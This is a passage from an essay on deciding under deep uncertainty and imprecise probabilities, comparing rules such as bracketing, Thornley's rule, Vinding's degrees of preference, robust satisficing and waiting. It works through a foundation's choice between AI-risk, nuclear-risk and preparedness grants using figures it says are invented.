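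One of the competition's judges doubted that this settles such cases, because it depends on how we pick out the people. In the same table, if the beneficiaries are "the city the enemy attacks" and "the city the enemy spares", the spared city is certain to lose 20 lives if the foundation builds shelters. The foundation then has no beneficiary to set aside, and bottom-up bracketing selects food. Since renaming the cities changes the verdict, a defender of the rule needs to explain which names count. The defender can reply that real people live in the northern city, whereas "the spared city" is only a description. That reply is fair for people who already exist, but it works less well for future people, because we can identify them only by description.

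Future people are a problem for this whole approach. Almost any grant changes who will be born, so it will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and they may not drop out of the comparison as neatly as "future generations" did in the first table. Clifton thinks bracketing by regions of space and time is much more likely to give guidance than bracketing by persons, but no one has reason to care about a region of space for its own sake. He leaves open whether to accept the less appealing unit to get an answer.

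### Deaths in this century

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes. We usually know more about what an act will do soon than about what it will do in a thousand years, so the donor will most often set aside the far future. They consider the reply that some events, such as extinction, would fix the long-run future so firmly that we can judge their value. They answer, drawing on work by Friederich, that it is still unclear how a grant would affect whether such an event happens. Even publicising a catastrophic risk could give ideas to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

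But "near-term" causes can include AI and nuclear risk as well as bed nets. An AI catastrophe or a nuclear war this century would kill people who are alive now, and bracketing gives their deaths full weight as long as the donor can compare the grants' effects on those people. In the foundation's invented figures, as before, a nuclear war has a 30 per cent probability and kills a billion people, and an existential catastrophe of either kind kills all eight billion. The nuclear grant reduces the risk of every kind of nuclear war by the same proportion.

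| Expected lives saved among people now alive | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI grant | 4,000 | 160,000 |
| Nuclear grant that removes 1 part in 1,000 | 335,000 | 307,000 |
| Nuclear grant that removes 1 part in 10,000 | 33,500 | 30,700 |

In the second row, which uses the original nuclear grant, nuclear work is better for the present population under both functions. The functions rank the grants differently for future generations, so the foundation sets those generations aside, and both versions of bracketing rank the nuclear grant first. Doubts about whether AI safety work backfires would not put the AI grant first. If that work might either bring powerful AI forward or delay it by a day, then on the earlier assumption that a month of lost preparation adds 1,000 millionths of risk, the AI grant could cause about 100,000 deaths among people alive today or save more than 400,000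 of them under function 2. The foundation could then no longer compare the totals for everyone alive. The nuclear grant would still be better for people in the countries most likely to be attacked, and the AI grant would not be clearly better for any group.

The weaker nuclear grant in the third row produces a different result. Suppose every nuclear war kills the same billion people, in the countries that have or host nuclear weapons. The nuclear grant lowers each of those people's chance of death by 30 millionths, more than the AI grant does under either function. For the other seven billion, the AI grant does as much as the nuclear grant under function 1 and 200 times as much under function 2. The foundation therefore knows which grant is better for each person alive, but it cannot compare the totals, because nuclear work saves more people under function 1 and AI work saves more under function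 2. Bottom-up bracketing has nobody now alive to set aside, so it gives no ranking. Top-down bracketing gives no ranking either, because nuclear work is better for one large group and AI work is better for another.

Bracketing therefore moves the question back to how much of each risk a grant removes. It helps the case for nuclear work in one respect, because it removes the enormous long-run stakes on which the case for AI work often rests. The two risks may also differ in how well we understand them. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* tentatively suggests calling an effect speculative if it is highly sensitive to things we are now unaware of, such as improvements in AI systems' design or new ways for humanity to die out. By that test, many deaths from AI would be speculative even if they came within 20 years. Deaths from blast and fire in a nuclear war would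 not be, although deaths from a nuclear winter might. Kollin and colleagues' rule instead excludes an effect only when the donor's functions give conflicting results about it, so a donor who is sure that AI work protects people now alive has no reason to leave those people out, however unfamiliar the danger is.

### Bracketing whole moral views

DiGiovanni has since applied bracketing to moral uncertainty. He starts from the worry that cluelessness may leave even cruelty to a puppy neither better nor worse than kindness, because someone who saw the cruelty might work harder on AI safety as a result. Most people would say that other moral views should settle such a case, but the usual way to combine views, which weights each view's verdict by one's credence in it, lets a clueless view swamp the others.

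Suppose a donor gives a weight of 0.9 to impartial consequentialism, with functions 1 and 2 as her representor. This view cannot rank the AI grant against the nuclear grant. She gives 0.05 to the view that only people now alive matter and 0.05 to a view that averages the two functions equally and counts 100 trillion future lives. The averaging view favours the AI grant by 725 million lives, but at a weight of 0.05 this is far too little to offset function 1, which favours the nuclear grant by about 450 million at a weight of 0.9. The grants are therefore incomparable when the views are combined.

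Under DiGiovanni's rule of metanormative bracketing, she should find the largest set of views that together prefer one act. She has to leave out the clueless view, and the other two conflict. The view about people now alive favours the original nuclear grant by 147,000 to 331,000 lives, while the averaging view favours AI work. If she measures both views' stakes in lives, the averaging view easily outweighs the other and she should fund AI work. DiGiovanni concedes that views which favour the long term may outweigh others because their stakes are higher. For now he still leans towards near-term work, because he thinks the reasons for bracketing consequences are stronger than the reasons for acting on arbitrary best guesses.

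One title in the EA Forum's collection states the objection that the rule needs a way to divide up views, and that adding one destroys the argument for near-term work. The example supports the first claim, because if the donor counts the clueless view as two views, one for each function, each gives a definite verdict and she has no clueless view to leave out. DiGiovanni responds that we reason about moral uncertainty by asking what each whole view recommends and only then combining the answers. This makes it natural to count a moral theory, a set of beliefs and a decision rule as one package. But people who hold the same package may still describe it as one view or several, so the defence reduces the arbitrariness without removing it.

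### Thornley's rule

Elliott Thornley won the competition in August 2026 with a proposal that considers all the consequences. Under his proposal, the agent excludes every act that is not best under any function in her representor, and chooses an act that is uniquely best under at least one. His argument for the exclusion uses the result that, under standard assumptions, if an act is never best, some lottery over the other acts is better under every function. An agent who accepts this is justified in preferring the lottery. No such argument can count against an act that is uniquely best under some function, because that function also ranks it above any lottery over the other acts.

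Like E-admissibility, Thornley's rule excludes preparedness and permits either of the other two grants. To choose between those two, Thornley says the foundation should first ask whether other moral considerations exclude one. If they do not, he would pick the act that is best under the function he would name if someone forced him to give exact numbers.

DiGiovanni concluded that nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. If Thornley is right, that is too strong, because people are justified in preferring some lottery to any act that is never best, though they would have to find out which acts are never best. Thornley first proposed comparing an act with its close neighbours. It is hard to imagine a reason to think that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish does more good than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this shows only that $5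 is not uniquely best, since the three gifts might be tied. Thornley agreed that his test failed and instead asked directly whether ideal reflection could lead the agent to judge the act best, which he admits is much harder to answer. Extreme acts, such as giving away everything, are easier to defend because they have a neighbour on only one side.

Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but thinks being best under one function is very weak support. Staying at a comparatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one function and terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He would not let such support outweigh common-sense morality. In the three-grant example, the AI grant averts a tenth as much as the nuclear grant under function 1, and a foundation that makes the AI grant can defend it only by saying that function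 2 might be right.

Thornley replies that his rule concerns only impartial consequences. An act it forbids may still be permissible given the agent's other moral views, just as a consequentialist verdict about pushing someone in front of a trolley does not settle whether to push. This answers the worry that the rule conflicts with common-sense morality, but not the objection that it rules out too little. The rule excludes only bad compromises, so if the only options are one AI grant and one nuclear grant, it excludes nothing that maximality permits, except in cases of ties.

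Clifton also doubts that a funder who prefers neither an AI grant nor a nuclear grant to preparedness must prefer a coin toss between the two. Once the coin has landed, she will be about to make a grant that she doesn't prefer to preparedness. Thornley's rule at least never requires her to toss the coin, since the lottery's value is only an average of the two grants' values and so can never be uniquely best, and the lottery is used only in the argument against preparedness.

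A foundation should not toss a coin between acts just because Thornley's rule permits each one. Suppose one act is worth 100 if some claim is true and nothing otherwise, another is worth 100 if the claim is false and nothing otherwise, and a third is worth 60 for certain. If the probability of the claim may be anything from 0 to 1, each act is uniquely best under some probability function. But a coin toss between the first two has an expected value of 50 under every function, so it is worse than the certain 60.

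### Vinding's degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding objects to the demand for unanimity. Suppose an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a tiny fraction below zero to a million. Maximality permits an agent to do nothing even if only one probability function gives the negative value. If slight new evidence then raises the lower end to just above zero, she must prefer the act, although much stronger evidence in its favour had made no difference before. In Vinding's torture example, an act might at worst add a nanosecond of torture and at best spare a whole group of beings from lifelong torture, yet maximality would still permit an agent not to perform it.

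He proposes that preference should come in degrees, and offers a simple index as an example. If one act is better under every function, the agent prefers it fully. Otherwise she takes the range of each act's expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. The result lies between −1 and 1. A result near 1 means a strong preference for the first act, and one near 0 means hardly any preference.

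| Catastrophe averted, in millionths | Range | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grant | 0.5 to 20 | 10.25 | 9.75 |
| Nuclear grant | 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Preparedness grant | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The index is (10.25 − 3)/(9.75 + 2), or about 0.62, for AI against nuclear work, about 0.85 for AI against preparedness, and 0.5 for nuclear work against preparedness. The foundation would favour AI work fairly strongly where maximality gave it no ranking. With only two functions, though, each midpoint is the average of the two values, so the foundation gets the same order as it would by giving functions 1 and 2 equal weight, and an opponent of precise credences will ask what justifies that choice.

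The index is also more vulnerable to outliers than Vinding's attack on maximality suggests. Suppose the foundation adds a third function, on which the nuclear grant averts 50 millionths and the AI grant 10. The nuclear range now runs from 1 to 50, with a midpoint of 25.5. This one function lowers the index from 0.62 to about −0.45, a clear preference for nuclear work. Under maximality, the grants would remain incomparable. An outlier can block a preference under maximality, but it can reverse one under the midpoint rule, because that rule depends only on the ends of the ranges. Vinding does not claim that his index is the best graded rule. A rule that gave less influence to the extremes would avoid this problem, but it would need some measure of how much each part of the representor counts, which comes close to the weights that defenders of imprecise credences refuse to supply.

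Clifton's objection is that the index violates independence, the principle that consequences common to both acts should not affect which one is better. Vinding accepts that this can happen and gives an example with four functions:

| Expected value | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
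| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

The index favours A by 0.5 when the agent ignores the background and favours B by 0.5 when she includes it. Yet the background is the same whichever act she chooses, and might be events in another galaxy. Vinding replies that an agent who cares about the range of possible totals may reasonably care about what shifts it, and that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking anyway. This reply is hard for a foundation to accept, because the foundation would have to estimate everything else that will ever happen before it could say which of two grants it favours. Another rule takes the difference between the grants under each function, and then the midpoint of those differences. This avoids the problem because the background cancels.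 The rule also favours the AI grant, since the differences are −4.5 and 19, but it can rank three acts in a cycle.

DiGiovanni's more fundamental objection is that, when he tries to weigh everything that could follow from an act, he sees no reason to think that either end of the range is further from zero than the other. The degree of preference would then be as indeterminate as the preference it replaces. For example, if the foundation can say only that the upper end of the AI grant's range lies somewhere between 5 and 20 millionths, the index could be anything from about −0.06 to 0.62. Vinding answers that a vague degree is still informative, and that far fewer comparisons will be vague in this way than maximality leaves undecided. He has a point about the grants, because nearly all of the index's interval favours AI work. For the long-run value of AI control, where DiGiovanni's ranges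 include large losses as well as large gains, whether the degree is informative depends on endpoints that DiGiovanni says he made up.

Another participant questions whether the functions in a representor can be graded by plausibility. On his account, a function belongs to the set because the agent has no reason to rank any other function above it, so its distance from the rest is no evidence of how plausible it is. Vinding finds a sharp line between plausible and implausible functions unbelievable, and argues that plausibility declines gradually. If so, a function at the edge of the set deserves less influence than one in the middle, which counts equally against maximality and against a rule that uses only the edges.

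### Acting on a best guess

Lewis advises giving a single probability and acting on it. Michael Dickens, in an essay in the EA Forum's collection, also defends acting on one's best guess against the challenge of unawareness. In the three-grant example, acting on a best guess means making the AI grant if function 2 has a weight above about 19 per cent, and the nuclear grant otherwise.

The usual objection is that the weight is arbitrary, and the evidence that precise forecasts do well comes from questions whose answers people could check. A participant in the online debate replied with a wager. If cluelessness is true, no act is better justified than any other, so one loses nothing by acting on one's best guess, and if it is false, one gains. This would persuade someone with no other reasons for action, but DiGiovanni's clueless altruist still has reasons of honesty, loyalty or compassion,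 and by these standards she may lose something if she gives up her career to follow a guess. A foundation that has to fund one of the two causes loses little by following its guess, provided that it does not mistake the guess for knowledge and ignore later evidence.

### Confidence and stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposes a rule that falls between relying on a single guess and requiring unanimity among the agent's probability functions. The agent arranges these functions in nested sets. The smallest set contains only those that match her firmest leanings, and each larger set adds more of the functions she hesitates to exclude. The more that is at stake in a decision, the larger the set she must consult.

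Suppose the functions in the foundation's smallest set put existential risk at 4.5 to 8 per cent for AI and 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for nuclear war. The AI grant then lowers existential risk by 4.5 to 8 millionths and the nuclear grant by 2 to 4, so AI ranks first. The largest set includes functions 1 and 2, which make the grants incomparable. The ranking therefore depends on whether the foundation treats its decision as low-stakes, because it is a single grant, or high-stakes, because the grant concerns the survival of humanity. If the size of the possible catastrophe sets the stakes, the rule gives no ranking in the cases where donors most want one. One reply is that this is proper caution. Another is that the stakes depend on the difference a grant makes, which is tiny. But a tiny reduction in the chance of losing 100 trillion lives still saves millions of lives in expectation, so the second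 reply does not settle how high the stakes are.

Hill's rule also needs an ordering of probability functions by confidence, and a donor may have none for the long-run effects of AI. Kollin and colleagues say that it borders on incoherence to reject precise probabilities as arbitrary and then demand precise probabilities for those probabilities. Hill requires only an ordering, so the strongest form of this objection doesn't apply to his rule, but a donor still needs some basis for drawing the boundaries of his sets.

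### Good enough in most cases

David Thorstad and Mogensen criticise rules for imprecise credences as too permissive, and have examined robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy. A planner who follows this norm decides what result would be acceptable, then prefers the policy that achieves it across the widest range of plausible assumptions, even if another policy would do better on some of them.

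Which grants succeed depends on where she sets the standard. If she wants to avert at least 2 millionths, only preparedness succeeds under both functions. If she lowers the standard to 1, the nuclear grant does too, and at 0.5 all three do. At 4, the AI and nuclear grants each succeed under one function, and preparedness fails under both. The AI grant can never be the only one that succeeds under both functions, because its worst result is the lowest of the three. A foundation that can divide its money could also split it evenly between AI and nuclear work, which would avert at least 2.75 millionths under both functions.

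Preparedness is thus the grant that Thornley's rule forbids, but a planner who wants a dependable result may well choose it. Thornley could object that a coin toss between the other two grants has a higher expected value under either function. She could reply that the toss may end in an AI grant that averts only 0.5 millionths, and that she was never trying to maximise expected value. Her weak point is the standard itself, because nobody can justify it the way engineers can justify the height of a flood barrier. Nobody has a comparable reason for saying that averting 2 millionths of an existential catastrophe is acceptable and averting 1.9 is a failure.

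### Keeping the money for later

A donor who doesn't know which cause is better might build up money, knowledge and skilled people until she does. Vinding favours this course, and recommends research to improve estimates of what different strategies achieve, along with work to expand resources that people can later use for many purposes. He argues that discoveries showing an apparently good plan to be bad count most against plans that depend on a particular causal story, and least against preparing for the next discovery.

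In a simple model of waiting, the foundation learns in ten years whether function 1 or function 2 is right and then makes the better grant, but by then each grant achieves only a share *r* of what it would now. Waiting averts 5*r* millionths under function 1 and 20*r* under function 2. Under both functions, it beats preparedness if *r* is above 0.4 and an even split between AI and nuclear work if *r* is above 0.55. It beats the nuclear grant under function 1, or the AI grant under function 2, only if *r* is above 1. For a foundation that uses maximality, waiting is therefore another permissible option alongside the two grants, and the foundation still has to choose among them.

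The share *r* may differ between the two causes. One commenter on Vinding's essay notes that new technology can make a task far cheaper, which favours waiting, but that some opportunities disappear. If governments and companies settle how they will control advanced AI within the next few years, an AI grant made in ten years may achieve very little. Launch safeguards will probably still need improving then. If *r* is 0.1 for AI and 0.9 for nuclear work, waiting averts 4.5 millionths under function 1. It averts 2 millionths under function 2, because the AI grant is the better one there and would be only a tenth as effective as it is today. Under function 2, an even split today averts more than five times as much as waiting.

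The model also assumes that the foundation will learn something decisive. Months of argument did little to reduce forecasters' disagreement about AI risk. The foundation should learn more about that risk from ten years of experience with more capable systems, but it will learn much less about whether a future full of machines would be worse than one full of people.

DiGiovanni accepts that saving resources may be right for someone who shares most of his premises but thinks they don't apply to cautious measures. He says that such a person should save rather than pursue popular projects whose justification depends on arbitrary judgements. But he doubts that cautious measures are exempt, because recruiting and training people changes what they would otherwise have done, and some of them may speed up AI or start harmful organisations. Vinding agrees that such side effects could be large, but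 denies that this makes every comparison impossible, since the case for building capacity still seems to him stronger than the case against. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the side effects too coarsely to tell whether the reasons for building capacity are stronger, let alone by how much.
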